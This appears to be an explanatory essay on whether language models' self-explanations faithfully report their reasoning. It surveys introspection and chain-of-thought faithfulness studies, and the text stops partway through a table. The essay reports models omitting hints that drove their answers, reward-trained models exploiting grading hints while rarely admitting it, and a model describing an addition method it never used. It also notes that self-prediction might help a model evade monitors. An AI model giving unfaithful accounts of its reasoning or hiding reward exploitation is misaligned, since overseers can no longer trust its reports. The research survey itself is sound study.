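# Can AI models justify their decisions by introspection?

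## Asking a language model why it decided as it did

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People use these models to help with decisions, including medical ones, and often ask them for their reasons. A model's account of why it gave an answer or made a choice is called a *self-explanation*. Some researchers think that a model with accurate information about its own workings could explain its decisions truthfully. Others regard self-explanations as reconstructions that the model composes after the fact. Still others care less about where the reasons come from than about whether they are good.

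Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned rows of medical and other data into short descriptions and asked 18 models for verdicts. One description is of a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain of a kind that doctors do not usually trace to the heart. His blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar and resting electrocardiogram are normal, and exercise brings on no angina. One segment of his heartbeat trace is flat, which can be a bad sign. Asked whether he has heart disease, one model answered NO. Its explanation, several paragraphs long, was that this type of pain makes coronary disease less likely, the normal readings are reassuring, the flat segment means little on its own, and his sex and age keep the risk from being very low. It then listed the most important factors, with the type of pain at the top and blood pressure and cholesterol further down.

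Most readers would find this explanation convincing, which makes it *plausible*, whether or not it is true of the model. It is *faithful* only if it names the factors that influenced the decision. One way to check is to change the patient's details slightly and ask again. The changed input is called a *counterfactual*. Mayne and colleagues give the example of two heart patients who differ only in age and get opposite answers. Age evidently mattered, so a faithful explanation has to mention it. In their counterfactual for the man with chest pain, he has high blood pressure and borderline high cholesterol. Both factors were on the model's list, so a reader who trusts the list would expect the answer to move towards YES. *Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a model's answers to related inputs.

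None of the models was right more than 61 percent of the time on the heart-disease records, so a doctor who consults one needs to accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which is called *appropriate reliance*. An explanation might help with that, and so might a statement of confidence, which the prompt also asked for, if the model has good *calibration*, meaning that about 90 percent of the verdicts it marks as 90 percent certain are correct.

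### From the record to the word NO

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list through many layers. The numbers computed along the way are the model's *activations*. Within a layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers at "pain" come to reflect the "non-anginal" before it. Another step transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

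*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) writes a model's next-token probabilities as a policy π(a | s), where s is the text so far and a is the next token. If π(NO | s) were 0.8 and π(YES | s) were 0.2, the model would answer NO four times out of five. Insofar as the model makes a decision, it is whatever in the activations makes NO more probable than YES. The network doesn't have to put a reason into words at any point in this process.

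When the doctor then types "Why?", the software adds the question to the end of the text, after the record and the NO, and the network runs again, once for each token of the explanation. The software has stored the numbers that attention needs from every earlier position, so each layer in these new passes can read the numbers that the same layer computed there. This storage saves the network from computing the same numbers again from the same text. Part of what the network computed while producing the NO is therefore still available when it writes the explanation.

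An experiment in *Latent Introspection* (2026) confirms that a model's later passes can use internal representations from earlier ones. During the first turn of a conversation, the experimenters added a pattern of numbers representing a concept to the model's activations. They then removed it and asked, in a second turn, whether anyone had injected a concept. The probability of "yes" rose from about 0.8 percent to about 39.9 percent, even though the wording of the first turn was fixed and so contained no clue to the injection. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, likewise found that models have some ability to recall earlier internal representations and distinguish them from the text.

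A model that correctly answers "yes" when asked about a planted concept has not shown that it can report its reasons for a diagnosis. The passes that generate the explanation also process the patient's record and the word NO, and the model has learned a lot of cardiology, so it could write a plausible defence of a NO that somebody else produced. The explanation could read the same in either case, so reading it more closely cannot settle whether it is faithful.

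A language model can use its activations without reporting on them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that every computation in a language model runs over its internal states. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative uses these states too, but people don't usually call that introspection. They compare language models with computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. It is an open question whether language models do anything like what reflective programs do.

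### Before the answer, after it, and in general

Many models write out their working, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. The passes that produce the answer take the trace as input, so it can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written after the NO. In practice, though, the network may make little use of the trace.

Researchers do not always distinguish the reasoning a model writes before it answers from the explanation it gives afterward. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) counts step-by-step reasoning as one of two types of self-explanation. Mayne and colleagues randomly chose whether to ask for the explanation before or after the answer. When the explanation came first, it may have helped cause the answer.

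A general self-description concerns a model's tendencies rather than any one decision. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) recounts an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour. The models could then report which tendency they had, even though nothing in the conversation hinted at it. But a model's statement that it likes risk can be true without explaining why it recommended one loan over another.

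### Good reasons that were not the reasons

A *justification* consists of reasons that support a decision. They need not be the causes that produced it.

Suppose the doctor's message had included a remark that a senior colleague had already ruled out heart disease, and that deleting this remark would change the model's answer from NO to YES. The model's explanation lists only the type of pain, the blood pressure and the cholesterol. Each of these is a real reason to doubt heart disease, a cardiologist could defend the answer on those grounds, and the patient may well be healthy. The decision is well justified, but the explanation is false because it leaves out the remark that changed the answer. This does harm when the colleague is wrong about a later patient. The model follows the colleague again, and the doctor could not have learned from its earlier explanations that it would.

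Mayne and colleagues found a real case that comes close. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, to predict from 1994 US census data whether a white, never-married woman who worked full time as an executive earned more than $50,000. It answered yes, giving her occupation as the main reason. Its explanation also mentioned the pay gap between men and women and the low level of her degree, but not her race or marital status. For a Black, divorced woman with an otherwise identical record, it answered no. Because race and marital status both changed, the pair cannot show which of them mattered, and because the researchers took only one answer per record, chance may have played some part. Still, anyone who relied on the explanation would have expected a second yes.

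Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an incorrect prediction may come with a faithful account of the reasoning behind it. A doctor should welcome such an account because it exposes the flaw. The researchers worry instead about accounts with high plausibility and low faithfulness, which are convincing but hide the factors that produced the prediction.

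### The proposal, link by link

Naphade and colleagues suggest that a model with an accurate view of its own internal state would be easier to understand and to work with, because introspection could provide "decision justification and calibrated uncertainty", the latter even on inputs unlike those in the training data. They offer this as motivation in their introduction. Their experiments found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, but did not test justifications. Naphade and colleagues also warn that a model that can anticipate its own outputs might use this ability to evade the people who monitor it.

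Asking a model why it made a decision would have practical advantages if it worked. Researchers usually study a network either by watching how its outputs vary with its inputs or by opening it up and tracing its parts. Plunkett and colleagues add the method that people use on one another, "just asking". An answer in ordinary language is also useful to readers who can't interpret a diagram of activations. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinician whose model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. The clinician asks what would have to be different for the prediction to change, and the model might reply that it would have predicted low risk at 110. Anyone can check this reply by entering 110 in a new conversation, where the first prediction can't influence the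 second.

A model can, however, justify a NO with facts about cardiology, without any introspection. Introspection adds something only if the reasons the model gives are supposed to be the ones that led to its answer. The proposal therefore depends on a chain of claims, and a different line of research tests each one.

| Link | In the heart case | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has information about its decision | Something in the network carries the fact that blood pressure tipped the answer | Does a model know itself better than an outsider does? |
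| The report draws on that information | The passes that write the explanation use this fact, and not just general cardiology | Does the report come from the process that made the decision? |
| The report names the real factors | Blood pressure is on the list, and changing it changes the answer | How far do explanations predict behaviour? |
| A person uses the report to decide better | The doctor accepts a correct NO and catches a wrong one | Do people decide better with explanations and stated confidence? |

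A model has *privileged access* if it has information about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. If a statistician can identify what influences the model's decisions equally well from its past decisions, asking the model is convenient but reveals nothing new. The overview in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

A report is *grounded* if the same internal process or representations produce both the report and the behaviour it describes. Here, *introspection* means self-report that is both accurate and grounded. Naphade and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires only that a model form accurate, decision-relevant beliefs about its own policy. Formally, they pick some function f and ask whether the model can compute f(π(a | s), s) directly, without first writing out its answer. For instance, f might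 return the second word of that answer. Singh and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires both privileged access and internal representations about the model's other representations, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". A model that internally computes its answer and reads off the second word could therefore meet Naphade and colleagues' definition without meeting Singh and colleagues'.

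Some links can also hold without the others. A model might name blood pressure because every textbook does, and blood pressure might also have tipped the decision. The report would then be accurate but not grounded, and it would be wrong once the model's habits departed from the textbook. Those who see self-explanations as reconstructions expect this to be the usual case. A doctor can also decide better because of an explanation that is medically sound but wrong about how the model decided. Anyone who judges explanations as arguments can therefore require only the last link.

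### The human precedent

Psychologists had this dispute about people long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually all denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

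In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer in a later task. For example, "ocean-moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide" when they had to name a detergent. Eight such cues doubled the frequency of the target answers from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never cited them when explaining their answers. They gave reasons like "Tide is the best-known detergent", which may well be true but doesn't explain why the target answers became more frequent.

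Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by applying a theory about what would plausibly cause it, rather than by consulting a memory of the process. These explanations are right when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible. One result supports this rather directly. Readers of a selection from a novel misjudged how much certain passages had added to its emotional impact. Other people, who read the selection without those passages and saw them only afterwards, made nearly the same wrong guesses about the difference the passages would have made.

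The two psychologists acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that none of the studies shows that people could never report such causes accurately. In the continuing argument over the stockings, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) contends that sceptics who cite the case have misidentified what introspection is supposed to be about.

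People's introspection looks more accurate in newer work. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two films, each described by nine attributes in a table. They estimated from the choices how much weight each person had put on size, traffic noise and so on, then asked participants to report those weights. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies with homes and 0.57 with films. Decision scientists who saw a description of the home-rental task had predicted 0.44. About half of the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without such participants the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

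Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people can be right about their decisions by applying a good theory, so high accuracy alone would not have convinced them that people have privileged access. Morris and colleagues therefore paired each decider with an observer, who saw all of the decider's choices and earned money for describing the weights correctly. The deciders' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the actual weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. This is evidence of privileged access, though perhaps not of introspection in a strict sense, since people may simply remember how they have chosen in the past. The setting was also favourable, because the attributes were shown in a table and the instructions asked participants to pay attention to how they were choosing.

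This partly reconciles the two sets of results. People knowingly weigh size and traffic noise when they rent a home, but nobody would count the position of a stocking on a table as a reason. A model's report might likewise be trustworthy about the influence of blood pressure but worthless about that of a colleague's stray remark, so a test that covers only factors like blood pressure could make the model's reports seem more reliable than they are. Morris has since helped apply his team's method to language models in *Self-Interpretability*, which compares the weights that models report with the weights that their choices reveal.

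## The view that models can be taught to report their own reasons

Plunkett and colleagues believe that language models can learn to explain their decisions truthfully. In their view, researchers can measure how accurately a model describes its own decisions and improve that accuracy by training the model on correct descriptions. This is a narrower claim than saying that people should trust any explanation a model gives.

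### The attractions of asking

Asking a model for its reasons takes one more run of the model. Testing with counterfactuals takes a run for every changed record, and shows only the influence of details the researcher thought to change. Tracing the computation inside the network depends less on guessing the right factor, but researchers are only beginning to understand what the parts of these networks do.

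A conversation also allows follow-up questions. A doctor who reads that the type of chest pain mattered most can ask whether it would matter as much in an older patient, or what "low risk" means in the model's answer.

The most valuable answers would identify factors that nobody had thought to test. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability*, which sets out this research programme, describes a hypothetical diagnostic model that leans towards whatever diagnosis the user suggests. Such a model should report something like "My diagnosis is being influenced by the user's suggested answer." The doctor who mentioned a senior colleague's opinion needed such a report but did not receive one.

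Plunkett and colleagues hope that models will one day report more dangerous influences too, such as a motive to gain power. Researchers could treat such a report as a hypothesis and test it with the slower methods. Where no test is possible, they would have to judge the report by the model's record on questions they can check. The case for asking models therefore depends a good deal on whether accuracy on one kind of question carries over to another.

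### Questions with known answers

Plunkett and colleagues present their work as a step towards a proposal in Perez and Long's *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023). Perez and Long wanted to find out whether AI systems might have conscious experiences or desires. Self-reports are the main evidence for such states in people, but Perez and Long did not think that existing models' self-reports could serve as such evidence. A model that writes "I am in pain" may be imitating the human writing it learned from, or giving the kind of answer that human raters rewarded during training. Perez and Long therefore proposed training models on many questions about themselves to which researchers know the answers, and testing whether the accuracy extends to other kinds of questions.

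Some of their training questions are about whether a model can access the internet, how accurately it answers questions on some topic, or how it would respond to a particular question. Others are about its internal processes, such as which text in the input most influenced an answer. One is simply "Why did you answer the way you did?"

A model could learn to answer many of these questions without any introspection, and Perez and Long suggest ways to make this harder. Developers would remove documents that describe the model, or similar models, from its training data. They would also limit how much the model can write before it answers, so that it can't try out a topic many times and judge its own competence from the results. They would leave entire categories of questions out of training and test the model on those to find out whether it has learned something general.

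Perez and Long also want a comparison model that is trained the same way but on impersonal questions. It would learn to answer "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" instead of "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" If the two models later gave different answers to a new question about themselves, training on the personal questions would be the likely reason.

Perez and Long were not confident that any of this would work. The question "Why did you answer the way you did?" poses a particular problem, because nobody can grade the answer without already knowing why the model answered as it did. Perez and Long hoped that better methods of tracing computations inside networks would supply the right answers. Later researchers avoided the problem by training the model to act for a reason they had chosen, and then asking it about that reason.

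### Describing a learned tendency

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to have general tendencies, then asked the models to describe them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. For the risk-seeking models, the examples showed choices such as taking a 50 percent chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. When asked how it tends to choose between two lotteries, such a model answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that another model, which had learned to write programs with security flaws, could state "The code I write is insecure".

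Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments on models that anyone can download. They classed as self-aware every answer from a risk-trained model and 82 to 85 percent of the answers from a model trained to write insecure code. In a third experiment, the model played a game in which it had to get the user to say a secret word without using the word or revealing the aim. The researchers then asked the model which word it was trying to get the user to say, for instance by offering it a list of ten, and classed 56 to 72 percent of the answers as self-aware.

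However, a general tendency may be unusually easy to report. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the effect by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activations. A pattern that represents something like "risk" might make both the gamble and the word "risk-seeking" more probable, without the model having to use any information about its choices.

Researchers disagree about how much these results show. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* holds that the models must have used privileged access to their own internals. Betley and colleagues were less sure, writing that the model might be introspecting when it answers, or that its choices and its self-description might be "two different effects of the same training data" (quoted in Morris and Plunkett, 2025, *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*).

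A model's descriptions of itself can at least follow a change in its behaviour and the reversal of that change. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which earlier work had shown can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then fine-tuned the models again on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the worst of ten replies to each of 320 provocative prompts and had the models rate themselves, for example as good or evil.

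On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' average harmfulness fell from 0.71 after the wrong answers to 0.43 after the correction. Their average self-rating fell much further, from 0.62 to 0.14. The self-ratings were still informative, since their rank correlation with harmfulness (a measure of how well two orderings agree) was 0.79 across all 15 versions. But they made the corrected models look safer than they were, especially at the two smaller sizes.

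### A hundred characters with random preferences

Plunkett and colleagues wanted reports with more detail than "risk-seeking". They set up 100 characters who each choose between things of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. A character's options always differ in the same five attributes, and the character has a weight for each attribute, drawn at random between −100 and +100. A weight near +100 means a strong preference for more of the attribute, a weight near −100 means a strong preference for less of it, and 0 means indifference.

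To score an option, the researchers rescaled each attribute so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. They multiplied each value by its weight and added up the products. The character takes the option with the higher total. Suppose that Macbeth has these weights and has to choose between condos A and B:

| Attribute | Weight | Value in A | Points for A | Value in B | Points for B |
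|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 80 | 0.9 | 72 | 0.3 | 24 |
| Ceiling height | −40 | 0.5 | −20 | 0.1 | −4 |
| Natural light | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Walkable neighbourhood | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Quiet surroundings | −60 | 0.7 | −42 | 0.2 | −12 |
| Total | | | 18 | | 30 |

Macbeth chooses B. Someone guessing his taste would probably assume he likes high ceilings and quiet surroundings. With weights of +40 and +60 instead of −40 and −60, A would win by 142 to 62. Because the weights are random, someone relying on common sense would do no better than a coin toss at guessing whether a character wants more or less of something.

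The weights also explain the individual decision. A gains 48 points over B for its larger floor area, but loses 30 for being quieter, 16 for its higher ceiling, and 14 for its disadvantages in light and location. So if a model reported these weights truthfully, the reader would learn that A lost mainly because it was too quiet.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. In one prompt, the model is told to imagine that it is Jason Bourne and choose between two central vacuum systems. The first has 597 air watts of suction, a noise level of 68 decibels and 45 feet of hose. The second has 926 air watts, 65 decibels and 31 feet. The prompt also lists each system's dirt capacity and filtration efficiency, and the correct response is a single letter. The training examples never included the weights.

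### Recovering the weights and asking for them

A model may learn the weights imperfectly, and a truthful report has to match the weights it uses, whatever the researchers intended. Plunkett and colleagues therefore gave each fine-tuned model 50 new choices per character and analysed its answers with logistic regression, a statistical method that looks for the weights that best predict a series of choices. The equation is:

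log(P(A) / P(B)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄ + b₅d₅

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model chooses A or B. The numbers d₁ to d₅ are the differences between the two options on the five attributes, b₁ to b₅ are the estimated weights, and b₀ accounts for any tendency to pick the first option.

Macbeth's choice of B implies only that his weighted differences add up to less than zero, and countless sets of weights would produce that result. Each further choice between different condos rules some of them out. If the model keeps choosing the condo with the lower ceiling when the two are otherwise about equal, b₂ must be negative. If a character always takes the higher total, doubling all five weights would leave every choice the same, so the weights' absolute size can't be worked out from the choices. Correlation is therefore a sensible way to compare sets of weights. It is 1 when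 two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The estimated weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the fine-tuning had largely worked.

Plunkett and colleagues then asked the model for the weights directly. Each prompt again showed two options, but told the model to respond only with how heavily it believed it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, and not to give its decision. The two options were included to put the model in the position of deciding without having it state a decision. Each prompt began a new conversation, because if the model had just chosen ten condos for Macbeth, it could have looked back, noticed all the low ceilings and inferred the preference, as any reader could. They averaged the answers to ten such prompts per character.

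The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the fine-tuning was imperfect, some of the models' original, common-sense preferences might still have influenced their choices, and common sense would have helped them guess the weights. To check this, Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, which had not been trained on the characters' choices. The original models' reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

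A correlation of 0.54 is moderate. The reports account for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights, so a doctor or home buyer who relied on any single reported number would often be misled. But the result is hard to dismiss as guesswork. Singh and colleagues, who doubt that anyone has demonstrated introspection in language models, call it the "most carefully controlled positive result" in the literature.

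### Practice with correct reports

In their second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues tried to improve the reports. They took the models that had already learned the characters' preferences and fine-tuned them again on 50 examples, each pairing the request for one character's weights with the right five numbers. They then asked about the other 50 characters, whose weights the models had never seen in writing. They also repeated the procedure with the two halves swapped and averaged the results. The correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini, not far below what Morris and colleagues had found for people choosing homes.

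The "right" numbers in these examples were the original random weights, which differed slightly from the weights the models had learned. Plunkett and colleagues used the original weights because the differences probably reflected common-sense preferences that had survived the fine-tuning, and they didn't want the training to succeed merely by teaching the models to report those preferences.

The third experiment tested whether the training also worked for preferences that researchers had not instilled by fine-tuning, since it would otherwise have little use. It used 100 new characters with new kinds of choices, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and the models had to infer what each character would want. The researchers estimated the weights from 100 choices per character and compared them with the models' reports. After the training in self-description, the correlation rose from 0.46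 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This is the most encouraging of the three results for the proposal, because the training examples contained no information about Jean Valjean or his breakfast. But the absolute figures are weaker evidence of introspection than those of the first experiment, because a model can use common sense both to make its choices and to describe them, and the two will agree without any introspection. The rise is more interesting, but part of it may come from learning how to use the scale. A model that prefers low prices might rate price as "80" because price matters a great deal to it. That answer is marked wrong, and the model may have learned from the examples that the correct answer is −80.

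The step from fine-tuned to native preferences is also fairly short, since the model reports five weights in the same format in both tests. Plunkett and colleagues did not test other kinds of internal process, and broader transfer may be hard to get. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that fine-tuning a model on its own behavioural record could teach it narrow self-predictions, but the gains did not transfer broadly.

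### A report or a stored description

Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might have had "the side-effect of instilling a disposition to accurately report those weights". On this account, the training changes how the model chooses condos and separately stores something like the sentence "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings". When the researchers ask for the weights, the model retrieves the stored description and doesn't draw on the process that makes the choices.

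Morris and Plunkett call this *causal bypassing*, because the training produces an accurate report that is not caused by the process it describes. In their thought experiment, a model that has learned to take risks suddenly stops being risk-seeking. If it relied on a stored description, it would still call itself risk-seeking, whereas a grounded report would change along with the behaviour.

Morris and Plunkett think this matters even when the report is true, because training can't store a description for every situation a model will meet. A model that can report on the process itself has some chance of correctly describing a decision unlike any in its training, and people would most need an explanation for those decisions. Manifund's *Grant from ACX Grants 2025*, the page for a grant that Morris later received to continue the work, lists "real-time introspection" as the goal.

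The experiments with native preferences count somewhat against a stored description, since fine-tuning on choices could not have stored one for Jean Valjean. But they are open to the objection about common sense. The experiments with random weights rule out common sense as an explanation, but not a stored description. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) have since looked inside fine-tuned models for evidence that choices and reports share a cause.

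Two further objections concern what the reports are about. The first is that the models answered on behalf of Macbeth and Thor, so they may have learned facts about fictional people and nothing about themselves. This is less of a worry now that Plunkett and Morris have obtained similar results in similar experiments without the characters. Singh and colleagues also object that an outsider who can run the model many times can estimate its weights without asking it about them, which is how the researchers obtained the correct answers. The model therefore has privileged access only in comparison with an observer who sees a single conversation.

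### Newer models

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the first experiment on Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, in five sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose as the characters would, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report the new preferences. In a further run with that model, the correlation between the weights it reported and those it used was about 0.25 after 1,000 training steps, when its choices were already good, and 0.83 after 3,000. Only the larger of two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 gave accurate reports. The ability to report a preference may come with size and longer training, but a model can evidently act on a preference well before it can describe it.

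Most models in use have not been trained to report their own reasons. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four of them, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for a drug were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. With every choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni used the same model's other choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, then worked out which attribute contributed most to the preferred option.

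The two answers agreed 61 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 37 percent for GPT-5-nano on software to 85 percent for GPT-5-mini on policies, though the larger model also reasoned more before answering. Picking one of four attributes at random would give 25 percent, or more if the model considers only those on which its chosen option is better. Errors in the regression may explain some of the mismatches, since it predicted only about 80 percent of the models' choices. But the models' knowledge of drugs and software may also explain much of the agreement. Freedman and Toni had the same models rate each attribute's importance in a new conversation, without choosing. The top-rated attribute matched the regression equally often, so having just made the choice gave the models no visible advantage in explaining it.

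*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compares 35,223 reasons that models gave for recommending hotels with the attributes that influenced their choices. Every model tended to mention the more influential attributes more often, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But although a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1 percent of the measured influence, no more than 0.7 percent of the reasons mentioned it. The number of reviews accounted for 9.4 percent and also rarely came up. One model mentioned the brand in 55 percent of its reasons, although brand accounted for only 2 percent of the influence.

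Like the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings, these models left out an influence that nobody would offer as a good reason. Plunkett and colleagues' training does not address such omissions, because their prompt gives the model the five attributes and requires only numbers in return. A model could become very good at this task without learning to mention, unprompted, that it prefers the hotel at the top of the list. In the hotel study, the outside analysis uncovered the effect of list position.

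## The view that self-explanations are reconstructions

Some researchers think a model composes an explanation of its choice as it composes any other text, by writing what such explanations usually contain. They therefore expect its explanations to leave out influences such as list position.

Sarkar (2024) makes the most sweeping version of the argument in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. Suppose a model has produced an output O, such as the NO about the heart patient, and the doctor asks for an explanation E. The software runs the model again, and the model predicts a text that suits the request, one token at a time. A real explanation, in Sarkar's sense, would draw on facts about how the model produced O, such as its training data, activations or parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). If the model has no access to these facts while it writes E, E cannot reflect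 them, "accurately or otherwise".

According to Sarkar, asking for the answer and the explanation together, as in "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer.", may lead to a more careful answer, but nothing ties the explanation to the computation that produced the word "Paris".

Sarkar finds even "justification" and "post-hoc rationalisation" too generous, because both terms suggest that the model has reflected on what it did. Sarkar instead proposes *exoplanation*, a text that looks like an explanation but comes from outside the process it describes. An exoplanation can be true, and Sarkar thinks it can help people think critically about an answer. The danger is that people mistake it for a report of how the model actually produced the answer. New York lawyers, for example, became notorious in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT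 whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Sarkar argues from how the software works. A year later, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared one explanation by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, with the computation behind its answer. They built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million *features*, components that often stand for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They traced which features activated which others, then suppressed or boosted features in the original model to check whether its output changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

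When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it runs two computations in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the exact last digit. A feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The network then combines the results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, without carrying a digit.

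The researchers asked the model for the sum and then for a brief account of how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. When the researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. The model had described the method that children learn at school, but it had used a different one. Its account was right that it dealt with the 6 and the 9 separately, but it left out the rough estimate and included a step that never took place.

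The way models learn would produce this mismatch. During training, a model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the network to improve its predictions. The network can use any method that gets sums right to predict what follows "36+59=". When the text is "How did you get that?", its prediction has to match what people write in reply, which is that they carried the one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that the model learned to explain sums by simulating human explanations, but had to learn to do the sums "without any such hints". Training on human text does not involve comparing the model's explanation with its computation, so an inaccurate explanation can persist as long as it sounds like something a person would write.

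One exchange about one sum is weak evidence for a general conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes. They also traced how the network produced the answer, 95, but not how it produced the explanation. Their result therefore shows that the explanation was wrong, but not whether information about the rough estimate was available to the network when it wrote about carrying.

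### Hints that go unmentioned

The best-known evidence for the sceptical view comes from reasoning traces, which seem more promising because the model writes them before it answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few solved multiple-choice questions before each new one. They reordered the options in the solved questions so that the right answer was always A, which made the models more likely to choose A on the new question. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent across 13 tasks. The models wrote step-by-step arguments for the wrong answers and did not mention the pattern. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, takes this as proof of a structural gap between what models report and what drives their answers, rather than an occasional slip.

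*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) makes a general argument about chain of thought, the usual name for step-by-step reasoning, but a milder one than its title suggests. According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), Barez and colleagues accept that the written steps communicate something useful and can help people notice unwanted behaviour. They object to relying on those steps alone, and call for causal tests that connect them to what happens inside the network. Sarkar's view, that a model cannot explain itself, is stronger.

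The models that Turpin and colleagues tested had no special training in long reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two models that did, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. Chen and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted option when given the hint, it had evidently used the hint, and a faithful trace should mention it.

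Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint. Some appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people or with its own earlier answers, while others offered it a way to cheat, such as code that revealed which answer the grading program would accept. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

Three further results make these figures harder to dismiss. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out just to keep their reasoning short. Rewarding models for correct answers made their traces only modestly more faithful, and the improvement levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

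Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table lists Young's versions of the six hints and, for cases where each hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged it.

| Kind of hint | What the model reads | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
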